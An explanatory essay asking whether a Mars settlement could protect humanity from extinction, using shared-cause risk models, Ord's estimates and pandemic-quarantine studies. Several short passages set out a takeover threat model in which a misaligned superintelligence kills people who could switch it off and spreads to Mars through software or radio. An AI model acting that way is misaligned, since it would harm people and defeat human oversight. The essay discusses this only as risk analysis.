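# Could a Mars settlement protect humanity from extinction, and would AI follow it there?

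## What is the case for Mars as a refuge?

Settling Mars as a refuge means founding a human population there that could outlive a catastrophe on Earth. The best-known advocate is Elon Musk, founder of the rocket company SpaceX, who regards Mars as an insurance policy for humanity (Fortune, 2026). Supporters reason that a single event could wipe out a species living on one planet, but it would take a separate event to kill an independent population on another. Critics doubt that settlers could become independent of Earth, or do so soon enough. Some also doubt that distance would protect settlers from artificial intelligence beyond human control, which is one of the dangers Musk himself names.

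An existential catastrophe is an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Extinction is the clearest case and the one that matters most for Mars. The definition also covers outcomes in which people survive but can never recover, such as a tyranny that nobody can overthrow. A war that killed nine in ten people would be the worst event in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt.

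The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic reason for treating extinction as far worse than a catastrophe with survivors in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the step from peace to 99% as the larger loss. But he judged the step from 99% to 100% to be much worse, because it also prevents every later generation from existing. Anyone who rejects that judgment will see far less point in a refuge.

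A refuge is a place whose people could survive a catastrophe that kills everyone elsewhere, and carry on or rebuild. A bunker or a remote island might be enough. A settlement is self-sufficient if it can keep its people alive, raise new generations and replace all its essential equipment without imports. Replacing the equipment is probably the hardest part. Research stations in Antarctica house people all year round, but they depend on ships and aircraft for food, fuel and spare parts. Stockpiling supplies would only delay the point at which something breaks that the residents can't replace.

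A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than humans at nearly every task that matters, including engineering, persuasion and strategy. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. A misaligned AI can do little harm if it is weak, and a superintelligence might in principle do just what people want, so the worry is about a system that is both superintelligent and misaligned. Such a system might kill people without hating them, because they use resources it could use for its own goals or because they could switch it off.

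### The planet and the journey

Mars's surface gravity is 38% of Earth's. Its air is nearly all carbon dioxide, at about 0.6% of Earth's sea-level pressure, so a person outdoors without a pressure suit would pass out within seconds. Settlers would therefore live in sealed buildings and make their own air. Mars is about 1.5 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, and sunlight weakens with the square of the distance, so Mars gets about 43% as much. Dust storms reduce that further.

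Earth circles the Sun in 365 days and Mars in 687, so Earth overtakes Mars about every 26 months. A launch window, when the planets are positioned for an efficient flight, opens around each of these passes. The journey takes about six months when the alignment is good, according to Scientific American. In 2025, Musk was still aiming to use the 2026 window for five uncrewed flights of Starship, SpaceX's giant rocket, carrying robots from his car company Tesla. But Starship's development proved harder than he had projected, and SpaceX turned to the Moon first.

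Even if the rockets work, settlers on Mars could wait more than two and a half years to replace a vital machine. If it failed just after a launch window closed, the next window would open some 26 months later, and the flight would take another six.

Information travels much faster. A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes one way, depending on where the planets are. A question and its answer take twice that, so nobody on Earth could talk a surgeon on Mars through an emergency. But the distance would hardly delay a large computer file, so it would do little to slow a threat that is software.

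### From Sagan to Musk

The most widely read statement of the idea is *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), by the astronomer Carl Sagan. Sagan argued that asteroids and comets will sooner or later endanger any society confined to a planet, so a civilisation must become spacefaring to last. He was much more cautious about dates, and wrote of moving to other worlds, "Visit, yes. Settle, not yet." The book is named after a photograph that the Voyager 1 probe took in 1990 from about six billion kilometres away, in which Earth fills less than one pixel. Sagan took the photograph as a reason to look after Earth for the time being.

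Musk proposed a schedule for settling Mars in "Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species", a 2017 paper in the journal *New Space* that grew out of a talk he had given in Mexico the year before. He argued that humanity will either stay on Earth forever and eventually meet an extinction event, or become a spacefaring civilisation, though he said he was not predicting imminent doom. He wanted to cut the price of a ticket to about $200,000, roughly the price of a house in the United States at the time, and he thought a city of a million people might become self-sustaining 40 to 100 years after the first ships left. He wrote at length about fuel and engines but very little about what the extinction event would be, or whether it could reach Mars as well.

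More recently Musk has stressed how much there is to lose. In a conversation with the financier Larry Fink at Davos in January 2026, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said the overall goal of his companies was to "maximize the future of civilization" and to extend consciousness beyond Earth. He called consciousness "precarious and delicate" because we know of no life anywhere else. If Earth does hold the only minds there are, losing them would be worse than it would be in a galaxy with many others. That would make any protection more valuable, but it has no bearing on whether Mars would provide it.

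### Refuge, evacuation and archive

People who call Mars a "backup" often confuse a refuge with two other projects, evacuating Earth and archiving human knowledge.

There are too many people on Earth to evacuate them all to Mars. The ships described in Musk's 2017 paper would carry 100 passengers each, so moving the roughly 8.3 billion people now alive would take 83 million flights. The world's population also grows by about 70 million a year, or about 150 million between launch windows, so 1.5 million full ships would have to leave in every window just to stop Earth's population from rising.

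A refuge would need much less rocket capacity than evacuating Earth, but it would do nothing for nearly everyone alive at the time. A city of a million would hold about one person in 8,300, and the rest would still die in the catastrophe. The comparison with insurance is a little misleading, because an insurance payout goes to the family whose house burned down, while a refuge benefits the settlers and people not yet born.

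The archive is the most recent of the three to appear in Musk's public statements. He proposed it in the first episode of *God Coded*, an interview series from the American magazine *Tablet*. Giatti's *Were humans created in God's image?* dates the episode to 1 December 2026 and names Liel Leibovitz as the host. According to InternetUA's *Ілон Маск хоче створити резервну копію знань людства на Місяці та Марсі* (2026), Musk suggested that humanity could preserve perhaps all of Earth's knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. He fears a new dark age in which people lose the knowledge they need to build and maintain their technology. His example is Rome. Its engineers built aqueducts, but then, as he tells it, western Europe spent hundreds of years in the mud.

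InternetUA points out that this history is too simple. Some technical skills did vanish in western Europe, but crafts and engineering kept developing elsewhere and in parts of Europe too. Life.ru's *Запасной план для цивилизации* (2026) traces the idea itself to Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, in which a store of knowledge shortens the decline of a galactic civilisation.

Reports disagree about what the archive would consist of. Perfil's *El curioso plan de Elon Musk para guardar todo el saber humano* (2026) and Tribuna's *Elon Musk propone resguardar el conocimiento humano en la Luna y Marte* (2026) both describe text laser-engraved on stone or an equally tough material, which would last for millennia without electricity. Punto Informatico's *Il backup dell'umanità?* says Musk named no medium or format, and InternetUA gives the same account. The archive is only a concept so far. Perfil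 found no launch date or budget, and Tribuna adds that SpaceX has assigned no mission to it.

How serious the usual objections are depends on the storage medium. Punto Informatico repeats an estimate that the electrical engineer Alexander Wyglinski gave to *Forbes*, that lifting one tonne into space costs more than $900,000. It adds that the hardware would need ground stations for communication and electronics that can withstand radiation and temperature swings. These are real difficulties for a data centre but minor ones for a box of engraved plates, which needs no power and might weigh a few kilograms. The Tesla car that SpaceX launched into orbit around the Sun in 2018 already carries a small archive, a quartz disc containing Asimov's *Foundation* trilogy.

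Ensuring that survivors could reach and read the archive is harder. InternetUA points out that digital files are useless to people who have lost the devices, software and documentation needed to open them. Engraved text would avoid most of that problem, but someone would still have to retrieve it. Survivors who have forgotten how to build an aqueduct cannot fly to the Moon, and by the time their descendants could, they would have rediscovered much of what the archive contains. Copies buried in several places on Earth would be more useful to them. An archive that broadcast its contents by radio would not have to be retrieved, but it would again need a power supply and delicate electronics.

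An archive can't help if nobody survives, and Musk's reasoning in the interview seems to assume that someone will. According to InfoVaticana's *Elon Musk* (2026), he thinks in long cycles, in which this civilisation may fall but will rise again if a core remains. A refuge is meant to supply that core, and an archive might speed up the recovery. An archive would also be useful in a refuge on Mars, where a small population would have to maintain the skills of an entire industrial economy with very few specialists in each.

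### The argument in five premises

Supporters of a Mars refuge rarely state their argument in full. It needs at least five premises, each of which can be tested with a separate question.

1. Some event could kill everyone on Earth. Which events could do that, and how likely are they?
2. A settlement on Mars could live without Earth. How many people, which industries and what stocks would it need once deliveries stopped for good?
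3. Whatever destroys Earth would not also destroy the settlement. Could the same cause travel to Mars, or be there already, in the settlers' bodies, their machines or their software?
4. The settlement would be self-sufficient before the catastrophe came. How does the date at which it could be ready compare with the dates at which the main dangers fall due?
5. Nothing cheaper does as well. How much safety would the same money buy if people spent it on refuges on Earth, or on preventing the catastrophe in the first place?

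If all five claims hold, settling Mars is a good way to lower the risk of extinction. If only the claim about cost fails, a settlement would still protect humanity, but it would be poor value for money. If any of the other four fails, a settlement would not protect humanity. None of this affects the other reasons for going to Mars, such as science or adventure.

The premises hold to different degrees for different catastrophes. Kommersant's *Маск назвал угрозы, способные уничтожить человечество* (2026) lists the dangers that Musk named in the *Tablet* interview as natural disasters, a world war and uncontrolled AI. An asteroid that hit Earth would not affect Mars. A war might also spare Mars, depending on whether the combatants had a reason and the means to attack a settlement. A misaligned superintelligence is the hardest case for the argument because it could have both, an objection that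 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, raised with Musk in person years ago. A person can therefore consistently accept the argument for asteroids and reject it for AI.

The premises are also in tension. A settlement that depends on deliveries from Earth will die out if humanity on Earth does, whatever the cause, because the ships will stop coming. Until it is self-sufficient, it therefore gains very little from being out of an asteroid's path. The quickest way to build a settlement is to ship in finished machines and their software, but each shipment leaves the settlers reliant on something they have not learned to make, and could bring whatever goes wrong on Earth to Mars. Making everything locally would reduce both the reliance and the risk, but it would take longer.

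How much a delay matters depends on the danger. The chance of a large asteroid impact is about the same from one century to the next, so a refuge that is ready a hundred years late would still protect against most of the total risk. But a danger that peaks within a few decades could do so before the refuge is ready. If people build a misaligned superintelligence before the settlers can live without Earth, the refuge would be too late to help, however good it might eventually have been.

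## How much can a second planet lower the risk of extinction?

Suppose that Earth and a settled Mars each have a 10% chance of losing their whole population in a century, and that neither planet's fate affects the other's. The chance of losing both populations in that century is then 10% of 10%, or 1%. A third world with the same independent risk would lower the risk of extinction to 0.1%. The 10% keeps the arithmetic simple and isn't an estimate for either planet.

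This tenfold gain lasts only if survivors resettle the planet whose population died. With one planet and a 10% risk per century, humanity would last 1,000 years on average. With two planets, the average is 10,000 years if survivors always repopulate an empty planet before the next century begins. If they never do, the average is only about 1,470 years, because humanity is back to a single planet as soon as either population dies.

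The calculation also depends on statistical independence, meaning that learning of a disaster on one planet would not change the odds for the other. Fires in two houses in different countries are very nearly independent, but when two houses share a wall, a fire in one makes a fire in the other more likely. An insurer who multiplied the adjoining houses' chances of fire together would badly underestimate the risk of losing both.

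In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2023) sets out a qualitative case for spreading out. On this argument, a catastrophe must reach every pocket of humanity to cause extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and it is far less likely to reach them all if they are "catastrophe independent", as settling space would make them. But Gottlieb counts two pockets as independent if a catastrophe in one "doesn't necessarily cause" one in the other, which is much weaker than statistical independence. If nine in ten of the disasters that emptied Earth also killed the settlers, the two planets would still meet this definition, but extinction would be only slightly less likely. Gottlieb accepts that independence varies with the event, and concludes that settlements would remove only the uncorrelated part of the total risk.

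Gottlieb takes that conclusion from *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord agrees that humanity could probably survive indefinitely if it had a growing number of settlements, each with its own independent risks, but he objects that many risks are not independent. If disease, war or tyranny strikes one planet, it is somewhat more likely to strike the others. Ord describes misaligned AI and vacuum collapse as "almost completely correlated" risks. Vacuum collapse is a hypothetical event in which a bubble of altered space expands at close to the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Some undiscovered dangers will presumably be correlated as well. Ord still thinks that settling other planets would help, but not that it would be enough to make humanity safe.

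Ord's wording is a little too strict, because correlation weakens the argument gradually. If a pandemic that killed everyone on Earth had a 60% chance of reaching Mars, the settlement would still save humanity in the other 40% of cases. The strength of the argument depends on how fast the benefit shrinks as the correlation grows.

### A model with a shared cause

A simple way to find out is to split each planet's risk into two parts. Let p be the chance that a planet loses its population in a century, and let b be the share of that risk that comes from causes that would strike both planets. A shared cause then empties both planets with a chance of bp. Each planet's remaining risk, (1 − b)p, comes from causes of its own, and the chance that both planets fall to such separate causes is ((1 − b)p)². Adding the two gives the chance of losing both:

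P(both) ≈ bp + ((1 − b)p)²

The answer is approximate because the sum double-counts the rare centuries in which shared and separate causes would each destroy both planets. With p at 10%, the formula gives a 1% chance of losing both planets when b is zero, as before. When b is 0.5, it gives 5% from shared causes and another 0.25% from separate ones, or about 5.3%. When b is 0.9, it gives about 9%, so the second planet barely lowers the risk. Even if only a tenth of the risk comes from shared causes, the chance of losing both planets is 1.8%, nearly double the figure for independent risks.

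| Share of risk from shared causes (b) | Earth alone | Earth and Mars | Three worlds | Lowest possible with any number of worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.81% | 1.07% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 5.25% | 5.01% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 9.01% | 9.00% | 9% |

More settlements can never lower the risk below bp, the value in the last column. With n worlds, the second term of the formula becomes ((1 − b)p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first term stays at bp. When b is 0.5, Mars lowers the risk from 10% to 5.25%. A third world lowers it by about another quarter of a percentage point, and all further worlds combined would lower it by about a hundredth of a point.

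Treating "multiplanetary" as a stage that a civilisation reaches makes this floor easy to overlook. Arepo (2023), in *an improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, uses the word for a civilisation with at least two self-sustaining settlements, each isolated enough to escape at least one type of technological catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, that strikes the others. A self-sustaining settlement that was safe from a nuclear war on Earth and from nothing else would meet this definition. Arepo suggests that the risk to humanity might then decline as the number of settlements increases. It does, but when b is 0.9 a third world lowers the risk only from 9.01% to 9.0001%.

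*The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on the University of Oxford blog Practical Ethics, is more optimistic. It argues that a second world with the same yearly risk as Earth would at least halve the total risk to humanity. In the model above, with p at 10%, that is true only if shared causes make up less than about 47% of each planet's risk. The post grants that some risks, such as a malevolent AI, would threaten both worlds, but replies that reducing the other risks would be valuable even if the shared ones stayed the same. That reply is sound, because even a fall from 10% to 9%, though small in proportion, would matter a great deal to anyone who shares Parfit's view of extinction.

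Nuclear engineers use the same model for backup equipment. A reactor may have two emergency diesel generators in case one breaks down, but one bad maintenance procedure could disable both, which is called a common-cause failure. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, calls the method the beta factor model. An analyst using it assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group at once, never just some of them. Plant operators' risk assessments typically use more detailed models, but the NRC considers this one useful where information on shared failures is scarce, as it is for planets. The simplification matters little with only two worlds, but it would matter more with ten, because a shared cause might kill the people on seven of them and spare the other three.

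The handbook also lists the shared features that can make components fail together: service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. Earth and Mars have very different environments, but settlers who imported their machines would share Earth's designs and manufacturers, and perhaps its maintenance routines. The NRC's analysts usually keep diesel generators of different makes in the same group because the generators still have similar surroundings and maintenance. By the same reasoning, Mars would not be independent of Earth, even 200 million kilometres away, if the settlers used the same equipment and maintained it in the same way.

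### How large is the shared part?

The value of b depends on which dangers make up the total risk. It would be close to zero if asteroids were the only threat, and close to one if misaligned AI were the only threat and Ord is right about it.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks b is high, at least for people who believe humanity is in great danger. His paper *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) examines the hope that existential risk is high now but will fall sharply once people have settled other planets. He accepts that settlements could greatly reduce natural risks, since an asteroid or a supervolcano is very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But pessimists mostly fear dangers that people create, and on Ord's figures natural causes account for well under a thousandth of the total risk. Thorstad doubts that a few Martian colonists could hold off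 a superintelligence that already controlled all life on Earth, or that a group able to kill everyone on Earth with a pandemic would fail to get the pathogen to Mars. He accepts that the colonists might survive in some such cases, but doesn't estimate how often.

*Space settlement and the time of perils*, a reply to Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the claim that the risk from AI is almost completely correlated. An AI can spread by radio only if somebody receives it. Among many settlements, some would probably cut themselves off on purpose, and only a few would have to survive for humanity to have a long future. One reader objected that an AI able to wipe out humanity on Earth could probably do the same anywhere in the solar system, because people elsewhere would be easier to kill.

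The reply to Thorstad is much more persuasive for a solar system with many settlements than for a first settlement. If each of ten settlements independently had a 10% chance of escaping a hostile AI, the chance that at least one escaped would be about 65%. A lone settlement on Mars would have only a 10% chance. But the ten escapes might not be independent. An AI that found a way into one closed settlement might be able to use it on all ten, and the chance of a survivor would then fall back towards 10%.

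Extra settlements might even raise the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone everywhere, because each one is another place where it could begin. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that as civilisation spreads through the galaxy, the number of independent actors grows, and with it the chance that one of them creates a danger capable of destroying all of it. If each world had a 1% chance per century of starting such a catastrophe, the risk would be 1% with one world, about 2% with two, and 9.6% with ten. For Mars the effect is probably much smaller than this suggests. The chance that somebody builds a dangerous technology depends more on how many people are able to build it than on how many planets they live on, and a city of a million would add little to Earth's 8.3 billion.

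### Conditional survival

The shared-cause model fits Earth and Mars badly in two other ways. It uses the same p for both planets, although a young settlement would be far more fragile than Earth. It also leaves out catastrophes that strike only Earth but still kill the settlers by cutting off their supplies.

Slava Turyshev, a physicist at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, starts from a different quantity and so avoids both problems. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, lets E stand for the irreversible loss of Earth's population within some period. The conditional survival probability, q, is the chance that the settlement survives, given that E happens. For a settlement that is already working, the reduction in the risk of extinction is exactly:

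Pr(E) × q

Without the settlement, humanity dies out whenever Earth's population does, so the risk is Pr(E). With it, humanity dies out only if the settlers die as well, so the risk is Pr(E) × (1 − q). The settlement therefore lowers the risk by Pr(E) × q. This doesn't assume that the planets fail independently, because q is the settlers' chance of surviving if Earth's population dies out, which already accounts for any connection between the two.

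The earlier results are special cases. If Earth has a 10% chance of losing its population and the risks are independent, q is 0.9, and the settlement lowers the risk of extinction from 10% to 1%. q falls to about 0.48 when half of the risk comes from shared causes, and to about 0.1 when nine-tenths of it does.

### The cost of being late

A settlement still under construction gives less protection. For that case Turyshev adds up the benefit over time:

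Δp(T) = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) q(t) dt

Here Δp(T) is the reduction in extinction risk over T years. The function f(t) is the probability density of losing Earth's population at time t, or roughly the chance of losing it in that particular year. The function q(t) is the settlement's chance of surviving that loss and the disruption that follows, which is zero until the settlers can live without Earth.

Turyshev works an example in which a steady danger has a 1% chance of ending Earth's population within a century. The settlers have no independent capability for the first 30 years, and q is 0.9 from then on. The settlement is useful for only 70 of the 100 years, so it lowers the risk by 0.7 × 1% × 0.9, or 0.63 percentage points. Had it been ready on the first day, the reduction would have been 0.90 points. Turyshev uses these numbers to show how much delay affects the result, not to estimate the risk of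 extinction or a colony's reliability.

A jump from zero to 0.9 in year 30 is optimistic, since settlers would more likely become independent of Earth gradually. If q rose steadily from zero in year 30 to 0.9 in year 100, the settlement would reduce the risk by only about 0.32 percentage points. The timing of the danger can matter even more. If nine-tenths of that 1% risk fell within the first 30 years, a settlement whose q jumped to 0.9 in year 30 would lower the risk by just 0.09 points, a tenth of the reduction if q had been 0.9 from the start.

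### Why the dispute is about q

Advocates and critics of a Mars refuge can agree about the danger to Earth and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about q. It combines three of the premises in the argument for a refuge: that the settlers could live without Earth, that the catastrophe on Earth would not reach them, and that they would be ready in time.

For any one danger, q is the product of three chances, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the catastrophe comes after the settlement is ready, a 90% chance that it then spares Mars, and a 50% chance that the settlers can then last without imports. q is then 0.36. The product can't exceed the lowest of the three chances, so if a hostile AI had a 95% chance of killing the settlers, q would be at most 0.05 even with perfect life support.

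Turyshev gives reasons why q might be low even for a large settlement. A population that depends on a steady supply of imported controllers, medicines or fuel might not survive long after the loss of Earth. Pathogens, software, command systems, wars and astronomical events could also affect both planets. In his view, separation protects only against certain kinds of catastrophe, and only if the settlers have their own reserves, can renew what wears out without Earth's help, and have some means of containment.

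If q is low, even a small increase in the danger to Earth can also cancel the settlement's benefit. Turyshev points out that Pr(E) × q is not the net benefit if the programme changes that danger, for instance by drawing resources away from prevention. With a Pr(E) of 10% and a q of 0.1, the settlement lowers the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, but the whole gain would disappear if building it raised Pr(E) to 11.1%. With a q of 0.9, the risk of extinction would stay below 10% unless Pr(E) rose to 100%.

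More danger to Earth makes a refuge more valuable if q stays the same, but q is an average over all the dangers and changes with the mix. Suppose asteroids and similar events have a 0.1% chance of ending Earth's population, and the settlers would survive 80% of the time. The settlement then lowers the risk of extinction by 0.08 percentage points. Now add a 10% risk from a misaligned AI that would always kill the settlers too. Earth is in about a hundred times as much danger, but the average q falls from 0.8 to about 0.008, so the settlement still lowers the risk by only about 0.08 points. The risk from AI is therefore a reason to settle Mars only if the settlers would have some chance of surviving an AI that killed everyone on Earth.

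Even a small chance of the settlers surviving the AI would matter, because the danger from AI is so large in this example. If they survived one time in twenty, the settlement would remove another 0.5 points of extinction risk, about six times as much as it removes by outlasting asteroids. Making the settlement completely safe from asteroids would remove only another 0.02 points.

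## Which catastrophes on Earth would spare Mars?

A self-sufficient settlement on Mars would survive most natural disasters on Earth, and probably a nuclear war or climate catastrophe. But few of these events could kill everyone on Earth. An engineered pandemic or misaligned AI more plausibly could, and either might also reach Mars.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave rough estimates for most of these dangers. He put the total chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, the chance of one from misaligned AI at one in ten, and the chance of one from all natural causes together at one in 10,000. These are personal judgements, and Ord warned that each could easily be off by a factor of three. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even this margin may be too narrow, because nobody can be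 sure of the order of magnitude of some risks.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord gave no new risk estimates and said that none of the old ones had changed much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but that it was unclear whether the risks from pandemics and AI had risen or fallen overall.

| Threat | Ord's estimate (2020) | Could it kill everyone on Earth? | Would it reach Mars? |
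|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | Only a very large one | No |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | Unlikely | No |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Very unlikely | No |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | No known way with current arsenals | Only if someone attacked Mars |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Perhaps, if very close | Yes, as radiation, but settlers might have better shelter |
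| Vacuum decay | No separate figure | Yes | Yes, within minutes |
| Lasting tyranny | Part of a 1 in 50 group | No, but it could end humanity's prospects | Perhaps, through political control |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | Very unlikely | Perhaps, in a traveller |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | Possibly | Perhaps, in a traveller, in cargo or by attack |

### Disasters that stay on Earth

Mars offers its clearest protection against asteroids. In *Mars Is a Second-Rate Backup Plan* (Nautilus, 2020), the astrophysicist Caleb Scharf writes that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres across, like the one that killed off the dinosaurs, hits Earth about once every 100 million years. One about a kilometre across, which could badly disrupt civilisation, hits roughly every 600,000 years.

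A refuge on Mars only has to survive when Earth does not. This largely answers Scharf's objection that Mars is no safe haven because it is nearer the asteroid belt and takes about twice as many hits. The chance of a 10-kilometre asteroid hitting in a given century is about one in a million for Earth and two in a million for Mars, so the chance of both being hit in the same century is about two in a trillion. A much smaller asteroid could destroy a lone city, but it would have to land nearby. Scharf also grants that changes in the Martian climate might not much affect people in sealed buildings.

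A supervolcano can throw enough ash and sulphur into the upper atmosphere to dim sunlight and ruin harvests for years, but none of it would reach Mars. Mars has enormous volcanoes of its own, though Scharf writes that they have probably not been seriously active for at least a few million years. The worst volcanic episode he describes is the Great Dying, 250 million years ago, when vast lava flows probably helped to wipe out 96% of marine species and about 70% of land vertebrates. The lava came in pulses over tens of thousands of years or more. A single eruption would be much briefer, and people with stored food would probably live through it.

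Climate change would not affect Mars either, but it is hard to see how it could kill everyone on Earth. Most of the extinction risk comes from the most extreme warming, which now looks less likely. Ord points out that emissions are on a path between the lower two of the four standard scenarios. The UN's climate panel has also narrowed its likely range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Even a badly overheated Earth would have breathable air, and its polar regions would be far easier to live in than Mars.

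Ord thinks nuclear war is more dangerous than it was in 2020, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought the nuclear powers closer to fighting each other. He also expects their stockpiles to grow. But he knows of no established scientific account of how an all-out war with current arsenals would lead to extinction. The fallout and soot would stay on Earth, and missiles built to cross an ocean can't reach Mars. Unless somebody deliberately attacked the settlement, the war would threaten it mainly by stopping deliveries from Earth. A settlement that still needed those supplies might die out even if people on Earth survived.

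### Dangers that reach both planets

The radiation from a nearby exploding star would strike Earth and Mars almost equally, because the distance between them is tiny compared with the distance to any other star. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), a paper from a search for alien civilisations, argues that a single self-sufficient colony would protect a species from war on one planet, climate change and asteroids, but that the species would have to spread across a large part of the galaxy to be protected from exploding stars.

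That may be too pessimistic about Mars. A stellar explosion would harm life on Earth mainly by damaging the ozone layer, which would let more of the Sun's ultraviolet light reach crops and plankton. Mars has almost no ozone layer to lose, and its settlers would already grow their food under cover. Its thin air would stop less of the initial radiation, so they would need thick walls or a few metres of soil overhead, but they would want those anyway to protect against cosmic rays. At odds of one in a billion, whether Mars would be spared hardly affects the case for a refuge.

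Mars offers no protection against vacuum decay, which Ord calls vacuum collapse. If empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state, a small region could drop into a lower one and form a bubble. Inside the bubble the laws of physics would be different, and atoms as we know them might not hold together. The bubble would expand at nearly the speed of light, so if it formed at Earth, it would reach Mars 3 to 22 minutes later, and nobody there would see it coming.

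A lasting tyranny on Earth would leave people alive on both planets, but a free and self-sufficient Mars might preserve a decent society while Earth had none. A government that controlled Earth could also control the settlers for as long as they needed its spare parts. Once they could make their own, it would have to send forces or find allies among them. Distance would make Mars harder to rule from Earth, but even a self-sufficient Mars might easily fall under local tyranny, because anyone who controlled the air supply could threaten the whole population.

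### The journey as a quarantine

A disease can reach Mars only if somebody carries it there, in a body or in cargo. The flight takes about six months, so it acts as a quarantine. The infection may run out of people to infect and disappear before the ship arrives. If people on board fall ill, the settlers can isolate all the passengers until the danger has passed.

Long voyages stopped many diseases in the past. Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith (2024), in *Transoceanic pathogen transfer in the age of sail and steam*, built a computer model of outbreaks on ships. Each simulated voyage begins with one infected person, infection and recovery depend partly on chance, and the disease arrives if anyone still has it at the end. On a 3-day steamship voyage from Oregon to San Francisco with 74 passengers, influenza had a 66% chance of arriving. The convict ship *America* took 180 days, about as long as a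 flight to Mars, to sail from the United Kingdom to Australia with 175 people. On that voyage, influenza and measles each had less than a one in 1,000 chance of arriving, and smallpox had a chance of about one in 1,000.

For the *America*, Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith assumed that only 5% of the people on board could catch the disease. Everyone might be susceptible to a new pathogen, but that would not necessarily help it last. They also simulated a ship carrying 100 people, the number of passengers in Musk's 2017 design, with no immunity. The disease had an average incubation period of five days, followed by five days of infectiousness. When it was very contagious, it usually spread quickly through the ship and disappeared in 35 to 55 days. When each patient infected only about one other person, it usually died out within about two weeks, but it occasionally lasted 150 days or more. The disease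 most likely to survive a flight to Mars may therefore be one that spreads slowly.

The launch windows give the settlers further protection. If ships leave during one month in every 26, a new disease that spreads unnoticed for three months can board a ship undetected only if it first appears during the launch month or the three months before it. The chance of that is about 15%, and even then an infected person would have to be among the passengers. But a disease that stayed hidden for two years would have about a 96% chance of overlapping with a launch window.

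Outbreaks at Antarctic bases are a reason for caution about relying on the trip to Mars as a quarantine. *An outbreak of common colds at an Antarctic base* (Allen, Bradburne and colleagues, 1973) reports that six of 12 men developed colds, one after another, when they had been completely isolated for 17 weeks. Tests didn't reveal the cause. *Persistent parainfluenza virus shedding during isolation at the South Pole* (1981) reports that healthy young adults at the American station shed parainfluenza viruses, which cause cold-like illnesses, throughout an eight-and-a-half-month winter. People fell ill after 10 and 29 weeks of isolation. A ship that left Earth on the first day of that isolation would have reached Mars before the second outbreak.

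These illnesses were mild, but they show a gap in the shipboard model, which assumes that everyone who catches a disease soon recovers and stops spreading it. Some infections last for years. Untreated HIV typically takes most of a decade to cause serious illness, and tuberculosis can lie dormant for longer. Neither disease could wipe out humanity in its current form, but one with a similar delay that also spread easily through the air could become established on Mars before anyone knew it existed.

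Better testing would help. Ord is hopeful about metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and compares it with that of known organisms. It might reveal a new virus in passengers who feel well, and a six-month flight would leave plenty of time to repeat the test. The test could still miss a dormant infection in tissue nobody had sampled.

Cargo needs its own quarantine. Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith leave contaminated objects out of their model, but note that smallpox's relatives can remain infectious on surfaces for weeks. Most viruses would be harmless after six months at room temperature. Freezing can preserve them for much longer, and some bacteria form spores that survive for decades. Frozen food, seeds and medical samples would be the imports most likely to carry live pathogens.

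Antarctica also shows how a good quarantine can fail. According to *An exploration of the political, social, economic and cultural factors*, a study of early responses to Covid, bases there kept visitors away from their staff, left cargo untouched for 72 hours and disinfected it. At least 1,000 people at 38 stations avoided the virus through the winter of 2020. By December it had infected 36 people at a Chilean station. The outbreak stayed there, partly because the bases had little contact with one another. Settlers on Mars could likewise live in several towns, each with its own air and supplies and able to close itself off from the others.

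### Accidents and attacks

Ord thinks engineered pandemics are about 300 times as likely as natural ones to cause an existential catastrophe. Natural diseases evolve to spread, and killing every host rarely helps them do that. People who alter a pathogen can give it combinations of traits that evolution would be unlikely to produce. It could then escape by accident, or someone could release it on purpose.

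The journey to Mars would offer good protection against a pathogen that escaped from a laboratory by accident. Some laboratories make pathogens deadlier or more contagious to study them, and Ord says their record of escapes is worse than people realise. He adds that credible investigations are about evenly split on whether Covid began with a laboratory escape. But nobody would have timed an accidental escape to coincide with a launch window, or designed the pathogen to stay hidden for a six-month flight. Unless the pathogen happened to have a long incubation period, people on Earth would probably notice the outbreak before the next ships left, or the crew would notice it on the way.

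Thorstad doubts that Mars would escape a deliberate pandemic, because the attackers could plan for the journey. A group that wanted to kill everyone could infect a passenger, hide a sample of the pathogen in the cargo or recruit a settler. But it would have to succeed in every sealed town, and a settlement could test its few arrivals far more thoroughly than a large country could. Thorstad's doubt is strongest for a small settlement with one shared air supply, which is probably how any settlement would start.

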